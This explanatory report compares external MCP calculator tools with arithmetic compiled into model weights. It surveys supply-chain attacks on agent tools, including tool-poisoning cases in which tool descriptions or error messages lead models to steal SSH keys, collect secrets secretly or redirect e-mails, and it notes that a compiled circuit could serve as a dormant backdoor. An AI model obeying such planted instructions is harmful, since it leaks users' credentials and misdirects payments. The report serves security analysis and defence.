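# Does moving computation from external tools into model weights shrink or relocate the attack surface?

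## Tools, model weights and their supply chains

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, which makes it a poor calculator. Developers usually connect the model to an ordinary program that does the calculation and returns the answer. A newer approach builds the calculation into the model's weights, the numbers that produce its text, so it uses no outside program. In both cases, the part that calculates usually comes from someone else, and anyone who can change it before it reaches the user can change the answers. Removing the outside program closes off some ways of doing this but may open others. Which effect is larger depends on how programs and models are distributed.

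### Agents, tools and registries

The software developer Simon Willison defines an "agent" as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A tool here is a program outside the model, such as a search engine or a calculator. The model can only write text, so ordinary software has to pick out its tool requests, run the tools, and add the results to the text that the model reads next.

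Most of this traffic now follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for how agents find and call tools. It was created by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls it the de facto standard for communication among AI services. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through the protocol, and it can run on the user's own computer or on a remote machine. The Model Context Protocol's documentation (2025) gives an example of each: a file-system server that runs locally, and a server from the company Sentry that runs on Sentry's platform.

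People mostly get such programs from a registry, a public store of packages or models. npm holds JavaScript packages, PyPI holds Python packages, and Hugging Face holds models and datasets. MCP has its own registry, which stores only pointers to code on npm, PyPI or elsewhere, according to the Model Context Protocol's page *The MCP Registry*. Its maintainers check that a publisher controls the account or web domain in the server's name, but leave security scanning to the package registries and the marketplaces that reuse the list. A listing is therefore evidence of who published a server, but not of what its code does.

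### Weights, fine-tunes and adapters

A model's weights are the numbers, usually several billion, that determine what it computes. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights. Few organisations produce weights from scratch, since it is much cheaper to train an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. The result is called a fine-tune. An adapter is a small file of added weights, often of the type known as LoRA, that changes a base model's behaviour without modifying the base model's file.

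A fine-tuned model can itself be fine-tuned. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced the ancestry of 109,211 models on Hugging Face. Most stood alone or had only a generation or two of descendants, but the longest chain ran to 40 generations, and 42.8% of the models that served as a base for others were already fine-tunes. Twenty-six original models had family trees more than 1,000 models wide. Someone who downloads a model may therefore be relying on several earlier developers without knowing who they are, and a fault in one popular ancestor could in principle spread to many other models.

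### Two kinds of supply chain

A software component's supply chain is everything and everyone that contributes to it before it runs on the user's machine. Even a tiny tool can have a long one. PyPI's *Calculator MCP Server* is a 4.2-kilobyte package with a single tool, `calculate`, which evaluates an arithmetic expression given as text. Its author wrote very little code because the package relies on a library, maintained by other people, to handle the protocol.

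On Socket's *calc mcp server* page, the developer of a competing calculator describes how an older calculator package broke. The package accepted version 1.4.1 or later of a library it depended on. When the library's maintainers released version 2, they removed a module that the calculator needed. Installations that fetched the latest versions began to crash on starting, and brought down other servers that shared the same host process. This is a rival's account, and the breakage was an accident, but the calculator's behaviour on users' machines changed although nobody had changed the calculator itself. A hostile maintainer of the library could have changed its behaviour deliberately in the same way.

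A model's supply chain has more kinds of link than a tool's. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance co-signed by agencies from seven other countries, lists training data, the model, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) places language models in the middle of the chain, with datasets upstream and applications downstream, and maps the links among 708 datasets, 3,988 models and 12,180 software repositories. The chain also includes a good deal of ordinary code, since a file of weights does nothing until a program loads and runs it.

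A reader can usually open a software package's code, see which libraries it loads, and inspect them. A model's weights file does not show who contributed what, because training mixes the data together and no particular weight belongs to a particular document.

### One invoice total, two ways

Suppose a company uses an agent to total supplier invoices. The agent has read three invoices, for $4,123.50, $2,689.75 and $1,534.80, and written the amounts in cents as the six-digit whole numbers 412350, 268975 and 153480. The correct total is 834805, or $8,348.05.

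In version A the company installs a small calculator server from PyPI, much like the package above. The setup instructions for that package come to a few lines of configuration, which give its name and no version number. A request then goes through these steps, in the order that the Model Context Protocol's specification page *Tools* (2026) lays down:

1. The agent's software contains an MCP client, the part that speaks the protocol. The client starts the calculator server as a second program on the same machine, downloading the package first if necessary.
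2. The client asks the server which tools it has. The server replies with a name, a description in plain English, and the format of the input it expects.
3. The software puts that description into the model's input along with the user's request. The model writes a request to run `calculate` on `412350 + 268975 + 153480`.
4. The client passes the request to the server. At this point the specification recommends that a person should be able to refuse the call.
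5. The server evaluates the expression and returns `834805` as text.
6. The software adds this text to the model's input, and the model writes the total into its answer.

The calculator's author supplies both the arithmetic and the description that the model reads in step 3, and the specification allows a server's list of tools to change over time. Even a perfect calculator does not guarantee a correct total, because the model still copies the amounts into the request and copies the answer out.

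Version B has no calculator program. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) derived weights directly from the rules of arithmetic, without training, and added them to two small public models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. Such weights form a compiled circuit, one of several ways to put a function into a model. The company in the example downloads a Granite checkpoint to which someone has already added such a circuit.

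The request now stays inside the model, so no second program receives the amounts and no text comes in from outside. Sah's circuit handles two whole numbers at a time. It stays inactive if the expression contains a dollar sign, a comma, a decimal point or a longer chain of operations, which is why the amounts are in whole cents. The model's text therefore has to contain `412350 + 268975 =`. Granite splits numbers into chunks of one to three digits and processes them through 40 successive layers. The first 11 layers gather the chunks of both numbers and check that the expression has a form the circuit can handle. The next 19 do the addition, and the last ten turn the result back into chunks of text, producing `681325`. The circuit then becomes inactive, and the ordinary model continues the sentence. A second expression, `681325 + 153480 =`, adds the third invoice and gives 834805.

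Sah tested the method on 1,200 problems that mixed addition, subtraction and multiplication of numbers with up to six digits. The table shows how often the first whole number in the answer was correct.

| Arrangement | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 15.67% | 47.33% |
| Model with compiled circuit | 97.08% | 99.50% |
| Model with external Python program | 100% | no figure |

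The plain Granite model is useless for invoices, and the circuit nearly fixes it. Some of the remaining errors arise after the calculation. The circuit's own digits were right 99.17% of the time, but the ordinary model sometimes spoiled the number by adding more characters. The external program made no errors, so a company that already has a working calculator would gain no accuracy from version B. It would need another reason to switch, and security is one of those Sah offers.

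### What would count as shrinking or relocating

NIST, the US standards agency, defines an attack surface as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, affect the system or extract data.

Some points are much more useful to an attacker than others, so counting them is not enough. A part's reach is what an attacker who controlled it could read, change or send, and this can be far more than the part needs for its job. The calculator in version A needs to see only one line of digits. But the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a local server like this one runs with the same privileges as the client that started it, so unless the company confines the calculator, it can open any file the client can.

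The circuit in version B cannot open files, because weights directly influence only the text that the model writes. For a model that only answers questions, that may limit what an attacker can do. An agent's text, however, can trigger actions. If this agent can also send e-mail or approve payments, somebody who controls its weights can try to make it do those things, or anything else its permissions allow.

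Moving a calculation into the weights shrinks the attack surface if fewer parties can alter the result, or if those who can alter it can affect less than before. It relocates the attack surface if different parties gain the same power over the result, or if that power now comes from access to different files. Both can happen at once, and a company might well find that fewer parties can alter the result but one of them can now affect more.

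Version A already contains a language model, whose developers could affect the total. Dropping the calculator removes its author, the maintainers of its library, and PyPI as its distributor from the supply chain. Whom the company must trust instead depends on where the new weights come from. If IBM shipped Granite with the circuit in place, no new party would enter the chain, and the move would seem to reduce the attack surface. If the company uses a checkpoint that a stranger has modified, the stranger gains the calculator author's power to falsify totals and may also gain influence over everything else the model writes. The company could also compile the circuit itself, but it would then have to trust the compiler.

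Sah argues that in isolated or regulated settings, running outside code enlarges the attack surface, and a verified circuit avoids the need for it. However, the circuit never activated on any of 10,534 test inputs outside its intended format. That selectivity is useful in a calculator, but it would also suit a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present. Sah concludes that ordinary testing cannot reliably detect this kind of dormant behaviour.

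### Four tests

Whoever has to choose between the two versions can put the same four questions to the calculator package and to the modified checkpoint:

- Audit: can I see what it does?
- Attest: can I check where it came from?
- Reproduce: can I rebuild it?
- Patch: can I fix or withdraw it?

PyPI publishes a hash of the calculator package, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A user whose download matches the hash knows that it is the file PyPI lists, but not whether the file is safe. The Australian Cyber Security Centre points out that this kind of check does not cover changes made before publication, so a package that was malicious from the start would still match its hash.

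## Choosing which functions can move into the weights

A function can move into the weights if its output depends only on its input and on knowledge that stays fixed. This includes calculations, conversions from one format to another, and a good deal of sorting and labelling. The company with the three invoices can choose where to do its addition because addition follows exact rules and needs only the numbers in the request. Many other tools cannot be replaced by weights because they fetch information from outside the model, such as today's exchange rate, or do something outside it, such as paying an invoice.

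Developers have four ways to put such a function into a model. They can compile it from a program, have a language model write the weights, generate an adapter from a written description, or train the model on examples. The choice depends mostly on whether someone could write the function as ordinary code.

### Compiling a program into a model

A compiler starts from an exact definition of the function and calculates weights that carry it out. It needs no training examples, but it needs detailed information about the model that will receive those weights, because each family of models splits up text and passes information between layers in its own way. In 2023, the compiler Tracr turned programs written in a small specialised language into weights, but it could only produce toy models that did nothing except run the compiled program.

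Later systems run much larger programs. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a model from the company Percepta that executes millions of steps of a C program within seconds. The model's weights contain an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The developer converts the C code into tokens, the units of text a language model reads, and the model works through them, writing a record of the execution as it goes. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) describes a related machine with eight layers and 4.7 million weights. It executes one instruction each time the data pass through the network, and it has room for programs such as a 284-instruction Sudoku solver. Its standard version stores whole numbers from −128 to 127, so a program would have to add up the invoices in pieces.

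In both systems the weights stay the same whichever program runs, so the function itself has not moved into the weights. It is still a program that somebody wrote, and the model now receives it as data. Neither system is a general language model, so an agent would also need a second model to handle language.

Sah's circuit goes further, since it puts the arithmetic itself in the weights of a model that people can use for other work. Sah widens the model's layers and puts the circuit in the new space, which leaves the original model's behaviour almost unchanged. On 4,392 questions that tested reading and reasoning, Granite scored 56.47% without the circuit and 56.92% with it.

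The circuit in Granite has 1.33 million non-zero weights, which take up 15.2 MB and make up less than 0.04% of the model. An ordinary checkpoint also stores all the zeros around them, which roughly doubles the memory Granite needs. Sah offers a separate loading program that handles the circuit on its own and keeps the increase to about 16%. But this program is another piece of outside code, which is a drawback for a company that moved the computation into the weights to avoid running outside code.

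Sah also reports a stricter measure of accuracy than the two in the invoice example. It appears in the last row here.

| What counts as correct | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit's own digits are right | 99.17% | 100% |
| The first whole number in the answer is right | 97.08% | 99.50% |
| That number is right and no decimal part follows it | 90.75% | 99.50% |

Granite's errors in the first row disappeared when Sah ran the circuit at higher numerical precision. Most of its errors in the last row occurred because the ordinary model added a decimal point and more digits. This happened mainly when the problem stood alone. In that case 87.0% of answers passed the strict test, compared with 98.25% when the problem was part of a sentence. The last row is the relevant one for somebody paying invoices, and the external Python program scored 100% even on that measure.

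The circuit also handles fewer calculations than a pocket calculator. It rejects decimals, long sums, and multiplications where the two numbers have more than seven digits combined. Sah's compiler can produce versions for four to eight digits instead of the usual six. A design for division got all 10,000 test cases right at high precision, but only 56.1% in the number format these models normally use.

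Compilation can also work for a function that nobody knows how to define exactly, if a network is first trained to perform it. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, trained a small network to generate children's stories, restricting every sum inside it to a fairly small whole number so that a larger model could reproduce its calculations exactly. They then compiled the network into 40 new layers and placed these in front of the 24 layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small conversational model. In test runs of 300 characters, the combined model produced the same text as the story generator running alone.

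The combined checkpoint is large, at 18.1 GB. Qwen3.5-0.8B alone would take about 1.6 GB in the same number format, and the story generator's 5.7 million weights would fit in a few megabytes. The generator also performed worse than stories260K, an existing story model with only 260,000 weights. Chawla and Dhiman measured how well each model predicted the next character of unseen stories. Theirs scored 1.145 bits per character and stories260K scored 0.894, where lower is better. The restriction that made exact compilation possible therefore seems to have left them with a bigger and worse story generator.

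They accepted this because the alternative was extremely slow. An earlier project, QwenPU, compiled a processor into a Qwen model and ran stories260K on it as a program. That takes roughly 25,000 steps of the host model for each character of the story, while LM² takes one. Anyone who compiles a function faces a similar tradeoff. An interpreter in the weights can run almost any program that fits, but it needs a lot of computation for each result. A circuit for one function is faster but may require changing the function.

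Part of LM² also stays outside the model. An ordinary program prompts the host model to judge whether each message requests a story, compares its scores for "yes" and "no", and starts the story generator if "yes" scores higher. In a test of 60 messages, the program handled 56 correctly and sent the other four to the generator by mistake, including a request for a haiku and a question about the history of the Eiffel Tower. With a calculator, an equivalent mistake would keep a sum from reaching the circuit or make the circuit interrupt a sentence about something else. Sah's circuit makes this check itself, without an outside program.

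A developer can also compile only part of a function. *Compiling to transformers* (2026) introduces Cajal, a programming language whose programs can leave gaps for training to fill. In its main experiment, the compiled part was a rule for when to reverse a sequence, and the rest of the model learned to use it. The purpose was to give researchers partly understood models for testing their analysis methods, so it is not yet a way to equip an agent. But it suggests that the line between compiled and trained functions will become less clear.

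### Weights that a language model writes

Building a compiler takes substantial engineering, so it would be convenient to ask a language model for the weights instead. In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do this for small networks. Astra received a description and the source code of a simple computer game and wrote out, in a single reply, all 20,486 weights of a network that played the game. It could not run code or test the result.

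Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at Britain's Alan Turing Institute repeated the work in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). MIT's network had scored 517 on Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to return a ball. Three new attempts scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra might have reproduced a network from its training data, so Goworek and colleagues also asked it for networks that played mirrored and upside-down versions of the game, which they had invented. Those networks averaged 515, while the network for the normal game scored almost nothing on either version, so Astra was evidently working from the rules.

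The MIT researchers had also trained a network of the same shape by trial and error, and it scored only 25. That low score makes the written network look better than it should. Goworek and colleagues think the trained network was poorly tuned, and cite other researchers whose trained network scored about 679, though with a different set-up.

Astra's networks look much like compiled programs. Only 815 of the MIT network's 20,486 weights are nonzero. Its first layer computes where the ball will land, and its second moves the paddle there. Goworek and colleagues had two models translate one such network back into Python. Astra seems to devise a set of rules first and then turn them into weights, which makes this route a kind of compilation with a language model as the compiler.

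If that is right, Astra should fail at tasks that have no rules to translate, and it largely does. Goworek and colleagues asked it for a network that recognises handwritten digits, without showing it any of the images. Its three attempts averaged about 50% accuracy, while training the same network on 60,000 images gave 97%. A simple method that compares each image with the average picture of each digit got 82%. Astra's result is well above the 10% expected from guessing, so it did turn some general knowledge about the shapes of digits into weights, but the simple method would be the better choice.

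Goworek and colleagues found that, even with the rules available, the networks Astra wrote scored only half to two-thirds as much as its Python programs for the same games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 can also write working networks, but in five of nine runs it used up its output allowance on reasoning and never produced the weights. These networks are also more than 100,000 times smaller than Granite. A company could not currently rely on this method to add a new function to its agent's model.

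### Functions that nobody can write as code

The handwriting result points to many functions for which rules work badly. People can tell whether an e-mail is urgent, or what a garbled piece of data was supposed to be, but can't give a complete procedure for it. Developers often send such jobs to a large language model on somebody else's servers. *Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) offers a small local replacement that starts from a plain-English description, such as "classify if this is urgent".

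Their system uses three models from the Qwen3 family. The first, with four billion weights, rewrites the description more clearly and adds a few examples. The researchers trained the second, which is the same size, to read both versions of the description and produce an adapter in a single pass. To keep the job manageable, it chooses how to mix 64 ready-made sets of weights for each type of component in the target model instead of generating every number in the adapter. The third model has only 0.6 billion weights and runs on the user's machine. It loads the adapter, reads the rewritten description together with the user's input, and writes the answer.

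Making an adapter takes a little over two seconds on the researchers' server. Each adapter is a 23 MB file, and all of them share one copy of the small model, which takes about 430 MB in its most compact form. The user needs no training data. But the standard interface sends the description to a compiler service, so whoever runs that service or trained the compiler can affect what the function does.

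The researchers tested the system on descriptions that were not in the compiler's training data. The table shows how often each model's output exactly matched the expected answer.

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Small Qwen3 (0.6 billion weights), instructions only | 9.84% |
| Qwen3 32B, instructions only | 68.70% |
| Small Qwen3 with a generated adapter | 73.78% |
| gpt-oss-20B, instructions only | 85.45% |
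| GPT-5.2, hosted by OpenAI | 96.09% |

The improvement over the bare small model is impressive, and the adapter system needs about a fiftieth of the memory of the 32-billion-weight model that it narrowly beats. But a company could also download the smaller gpt-oss-20B and run it on its own machines, and that model did considerably better than both. GPT-5.2's score is probably inflated, because GPT-5.2 wrote the test questions and the expected answers. The researchers kept only questions on which a second OpenAI model agreed. On 1,618 descriptions submitted by real users, the adapters scored 50.68% and the 32-billion-weight model scored 51.85%. So a company should expect lower accuracy on its own tasks than the main benchmark suggests.

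Ordinary code did much worse on this kind of work. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model write a Python program for each description, the programs were right 35.81% of the time. For 33 of 100 sampled descriptions, the program failed all four test cases, and the adapters got 63.6% of those cases right.

The oldest method is to train the model on examples of the function. This requires inputs with correct outputs, and computing time for every new function, but no definition of the function. The digit network's 97% shows how well training can work when good examples are plentiful. Zhang and colleagues also tried ordinary training, with the same small model and the same data, and reached 58.4%. A single set of weights had to serve every function in the benchmark, so that result doesn't show how well a model trained for just one function would do. For a company with thousands of correctly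 labelled e-mails, training for the one task might well be the better option.

Training is much less suited to exact work. Sah briefly trained adapters for Granite and Qwen on 12,800 arithmetic problems, and the adapted models got 42.2% and 61.7% of new problems right. The unmodified models score 24.7% and 73.7% in the same table, so the training seems to have helped Granite and made Qwen worse. A longer run with more examples would presumably do better, but a trained model would still learn arithmetic from examples and might get other problems wrong, whereas a compiler builds in the rule itself.

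### What has to stay outside

None of the four routes lets a model look up current data or act on other systems. Weights are fixed when the model loads, so they cannot contain a live stock price or a customer's current balance. The model also cannot send an e-mail by itself, because it only produces text. In one application, Zhang and colleagues combined ten adapter functions into a system that decides which tool an agent should call, and it scored 93% on a small benchmark. The weights compute that decision, but the tools are still ordinary programs.

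How many tools this rules out depends on what agents use tools for. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers, covering November 2024 to February 2026, and used a language model to sort them into three kinds. Perception tools read data, for example from a database or a web search. Reasoning tools, such as calculators, process information. Action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. Human checkers agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time.

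| Kind of tool | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Reasoning tools are the closest match to pure computation. On these figures, only about 13% of public tools are candidates for moving into the weights, and they account for about 3% of downloads.

The true share of computation could be lower, because some reasoning tools store an agent's memories between sessions, which fixed weights cannot do. It could also be higher, because Stein counts programs that run code as action tools, although agents often use them for plain arithmetic, such as adding up invoices. The count also leaves out functions that developers perform by calling a hosted language model directly, the kind Program-as-Weights is meant to replace.

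The download figures need more caution than the tool counts. They cover only 3,854 of the servers, leave out tools that run remotely, and count each server download as one use of every tool on that server. They probably reflect developers' experiments better than companies' everyday use. But the gap between 3.3% and 64.8% is too wide for these problems to explain, and the trend is against moving functions into the weights. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads to 65% over the 16 months, largely because agents began to use web browsers and whole computers.

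Some tools combine computation with access, and a developer can separate the two. A currency converter looks up a rate and then multiplies. The multiplication could move into the weights, but the agent would still need a tool for the lookup, and that tool might as well do the multiplication too. Information that changes slowly, such as a table of tax rates, is a harder case. In the weights, it would be correct until the government changed a rate, and then somebody would have to replace the circuit or the adapter.

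### Is the move worth making?

The usual arguments for moving functions into the weights are speed, offline use and independence from outside code. An agent that calls a tool has to stop writing, wait for the result and read it, which a function inside the model avoids. But the extra weights add time to every request, even those with no arithmetic. With Sah's circuit and its compact loader, Granite took 130.1 milliseconds instead of 95.6 to read an input of 2,048 tokens, and Qwen took 433.7 instead of 290.8. Whether a company saves time overall depends on how often its agent calculates and how slow its present tool is. Replacing a calculator on the same machine would probably save little. Chawla and Dhiman did not compare the speed of LM² with that of a separate story model, so their work does not show whether the move saves time.

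Working offline is an advantage over a remote service but not over a local program, since a calculator package also works without a connection once installed. Chawla and Dhiman concede the same point about their story generator, since a separate small model could run on the same machine, its owner could update it without touching the main model, and it might need fewer resources. Zhang and colleagues have a stronger case for working offline, because their alternative is usually a large hosted model. They add that providers sometimes change a hosted model without notice, while an adapter on the user's own disk stays the same.

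The remaining reason is to avoid running code on the host machine, which is the reason Sah gives and the one most specific to weights. If a rule forbids a model from starting other programs, a company cannot use the calculator package, and the only alternative to the circuit is a model that gets most sums wrong. For Granite, the circuit would then be an easy choice, even with a strict accuracy of 90.75%.

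Without such a rule, the case for moving exact functions into the weights is weak, because the external program is both smaller and more accurate. Goworek and colleagues likewise consider code a better and more efficient way to express a strategy than written weights. The calculator from PyPI takes up 4.2 kilobytes, while Sah's circuit needs 15.2 megabytes in its most compact form to do the same job. This comparison slightly favors the package, which also needs Python and a protocol library, but a company that runs agents usually has both already.

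The stronger candidates are functions that code does badly and that a company now sends to somebody else's model. Suppose the invoice company also wants to sort its incoming mail into invoices, reminders and everything else. Hand-written rules would miss many cases, and with a hosted model the company would have to send all of its correspondence to the provider. A 23 MB adapter could do the sorting on a laptop, but it would make more mistakes than a hosted model. On the main benchmark, the adapters got about one in four answers wrong, compared with about one in 25 for GPT-5.2. That error rate may be tolerable for sorting mail that a person will read anyway, but not for deciding which invoices to pay.

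## Assessing attacks on the tools an agent calls

A developer writes a calculator package, usually with the help of other people's libraries, and publishes it from an account on a registry. Someone finds it there and installs it. The agent's model then reads the tool's description and, later, the text that the tool returns. If the tool runs on a remote server, whoever controls that server can also change what the tool does. Between September 2025 and November 2026, attackers or security researchers found a way to attack at each of these points.

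Most public information about these attacks comes from companies that sell protection against them. Their accounts of the malicious code are usually specific enough to check, but their estimates of the damage can be little more than guesses.

### Authors, accounts and libraries

A tool's author can attack its users without breaking into anything. In September 2025 a developer uploaded to npm a package called postmark-mcp, which let agents send e-mail through the delivery service Postmark. The code was a copy of Postmark's own server, which is on GitHub. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing message to the developer. The security firm Koi discovered this after its scanning software flagged the change, and described the package as the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

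The developer first uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September, according to the security news site The Hacker News. These dates suggest a quicker change than Koi describes. Koi presents the package as a trusted tool that went bad after 15 good versions, and warns that such a tool can be legitimate for months. The package had 1,643 downloads in all. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were sending the developer between 3,000 and 15,000 e-mails a day. This assumes that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use, and Koi admits that it is guessing.

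Attackers can also take over an honest author's account. On 8 September 2025, an attacker used one maintainer's npm account to publish malicious versions of 18 packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. The malicious code targeted cryptocurrency wallets. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* explains that the official MCP library for JavaScript and TypeScript depended indirectly on these packages. Any server built with that library could therefore have downloaded the code, even a server that only did arithmetic. The malicious versions soon disappeared from npm. Stacklok believes a significant percentage of npm-based servers were at risk but reports no infections.

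The usual advice is to pin a package, meaning to install one fixed version instead of the latest, but this may not fix the versions of the libraries the package depends on. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports that pinned servers silently downloaded new dependencies in tests by the company Corelight.

Sometimes an attacker can take over a server's listing without stealing the owner's account. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 servers from six registries in mid-2025. For 212 listings, the owner had deleted the GitHub account and anyone could register its name. Another 304 were open to a similar takeover because the owner had renamed the account. Whoever claimed the old name could put a new server behind the existing listing. Li and Gao also found nine GitHub access tokens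 that maintainers had pasted into public setup examples by mistake, five of which still worked.

### Lookalikes in the registries

Imitating a popular tool is easier than taking it over. In April 2026, UpGuard (2026), a security company, searched unverified MCP servers for 43 brand names taken from verified ones. For each official server, it found between 3 and 15 unverified servers using the same brand. These lookalikes alone made up 10–16% of all servers in the registries it studied. Many probably come from hobbyists who wanted a tool for a service they use, and UpGuard did not show that any of them was malicious. But it also found misspelt server names in a collection of 18,000 public configuration files, which shows that people make mistakes an impostor could exploit.

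A second article that month from UpGuard (2026) describes an attack that had already happened. An engineer at OpenAI had written a server that lets agents read sleep and other health data from the Oura ring. A criminal operation known as SmartLoader cloned the server, created fake GitHub accounts to pose as contributors, and then got an infected version onto a public marketplace for MCP servers. Straiker's *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (2026) first reported the case in February. The infected download installed a program that steals browser passwords, login sessions, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Straiker saw a clear sign of fraud in the list of contributors, which left out the engineer who wrote the original server. The report does not say how many people were affected.

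The largest case reported in the second half of 2026 involved the same malware. In July, Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) described about 7,600 malicious projects on GitHub, an operation Island calls FakeGit. More than 800 of them posed as MCP servers or as skills, which are packaged instructions that give an agent a new ability. They appeared more than 600 times in public registries. One claimed to offer 263 tools for the data platform Databricks, but its download contained only the malware and a program to run it. Island counted more than 14 million downloads from about 200 of the projects. That count doesn't measure infections, and people who fake developer profiles could also inflate it.

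Agents made these projects easier to find. Island asked Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT for tools in ordinary language, without giving a link, and each suggested a malicious project at least once. In other runs, Claude Code detected the danger and refused to recommend the project. Agents can also choose unsafe tools when nobody is trying to deceive them. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that coding agents install abandoned servers that appeared in their training data, including some with serious flaws that nobody is fixing.

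### Damage at installation

Some packages act on installation, before an agent has used them. OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, describes an npm package that Amazon's scanning service flagged in June 2026. The package was called mcp-server-github, a name very close to that of the official MCP server for GitHub. When installed, it sent the computer's name, the current folder and a few software details to an address that the package's author controlled. The entry mentions no theft of passwords or keys. The address contains the words "canary" and "vulnerable", so the package may have been an experiment to see how many people get the name wrong. A standard warning in the entry nevertheless tells users to treat the whole computer as compromised.

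The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes a plainly criminal case from November, involving two servers presented as tools for checking a trader's activity on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. The security firm Apiiro ran them on an isolated Windows machine and found that the malware started before the agent's first tool call, so a prompt asking the user to approve that call would have come too late. When the user copied a cryptocurrency address, one part of the malware replaced it with one of the attackers' own.

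Those addresses received about $49,900 between February and mid-November. Apiiro counted money that reached the attackers' wallets, which may differ from what victims of the fake servers lost. The attackers also manipulated GitHub's search, and one of their projects came first in 18 of the 54 searches Apiiro tried. Of the 1,319 accounts that endorsed, copied or commented on the projects Apiiro measured, 1,222 appeared to be fakes created in batches.

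### Text that the model reads

The attacks described so far could also happen to ordinary software, but agents have a further weakness. A language model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish the parts it should follow from the rest. A sentence in a tool's description can therefore work as an instruction. An ordinary program ignores the description, which is written for people, and does with the tool's result only what its programmer wrote, such as putting a number into a cell. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) traces several kinds of MCP vulnerability to the fact that the model treats descriptions as trusted and then selects what to run.

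Security researchers call a malicious instruction in a tool's description "tool poisoning". *MCPTox* (2025) distinguishes it from an instruction hidden in a tool's output. A poisoned description can influence the model before the tool runs, while poisoned output takes effect only afterwards.

Li and Gao demonstrated both with a tool that adds two numbers. The tool also takes a note as input, and its description includes an instruction to put the user's private SSH key in that note. The model fetches the key with the file reader built into the agent's software. It then calls the calculator, and the key goes to the attacker along with the sum. The calculator's code only adds, so an inspection of the code alone could miss the attack.

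Li and Gao tried this in ten combinations of agent software and model, five times each. In seven combinations, the model opened the file every time. In the other three, which all used GPT-4o, it did so in 20–80% of runs. When they moved the instruction into an error message returned by the tool, the attack succeeded every time in eight combinations and in 80% of runs in the other two. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes identified the instructions as abnormal but followed them anyway. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may well be more resistant. By default, the software also asks the user to approve each tool call, but users can turn that off.

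In another test, the adding tool's description contained an instruction to change the recipient whenever the model used a different tool to send e-mail. This worked in most combinations, even though the model never called the adding tool. In principle, a calculator's description could therefore cause the invoice company's agent to redirect a payment, even if the agent never calls the calculator.

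Moving the calculator into the weights would prevent this attack there, because the calculator would no longer supply any outside text. The same attack could still come through any other server connected to the agent.

Real attackers tried tool poisoning in February 2026, in a campaign called SANDWORM_MODE that the security firm Socket first described. The campaign used 19 npm packages with names close to those of popular ones, according to SecurityWeek's *New 'Sandworm_Mode' Supply Chain Attack Hits NPM*. The packages stole npm and GitHub credentials, cryptocurrency keys and password manager entries (Raj, 2026, *SANDWORM_MODE*). They could then use the stolen credentials to publish infected versions of the victim's own packages.

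The malware also added a rogue MCP server to the victim's coding assistants. Every tool description on that server contained instructions for the model to collect keys and passwords without mentioning it to the user. Raj found that the server saved what it received to the victim's disk, and found no code that sent it elsewhere. This part of the attack may have been unfinished, but the direct theft did not depend on it. According to Raj's report, published by the security firm Endor Labs, the firm's scanner flagged the packages within two to five minutes of publication. That would have protected the scanner's users, but others could still install the packages until npm removed them.

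A flaw in Context7, disclosed in March 2026, shows the same danger in returned text. Context7 is a server that gives coding agents up-to-date documentation for software libraries. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that it has more than 8 million npm downloads. Library maintainers could attach instructions for AI assistants, which Context7 passed on unfiltered. Researchers at Noma Labs found that an attacker could use this to make an agent send out passwords or delete files when a developer asked a routine question about a library.

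Here the server's developers were honest, but a third party with no access to their code could have supplied the malicious text. Upstash, which runs Context7, added filtering. PointGuard AI's *ContextCrush Flaw Turns AI Documentation Into Malicious Instructions* reports no confirmed real attacks at the time of disclosure.

### Servers on other people's machines

A remote server runs no code on the user's computer, which removes the danger of malicious installation, but the user has to trust a machine that somebody else controls. In November 2026, *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) described an attack on the German web host Mittwald, whose MCP server let customers manage their hosting accounts through an AI assistant. An attacker found a flaw in the server and read the session tokens of customers who had used it. A session token shows that a user has already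 logged in, so whoever holds it needs no password. The attacker compromised 56 customer projects. Mittwald suspects that the attacker used AI tools, but its only evidence is the timing of the log entries.

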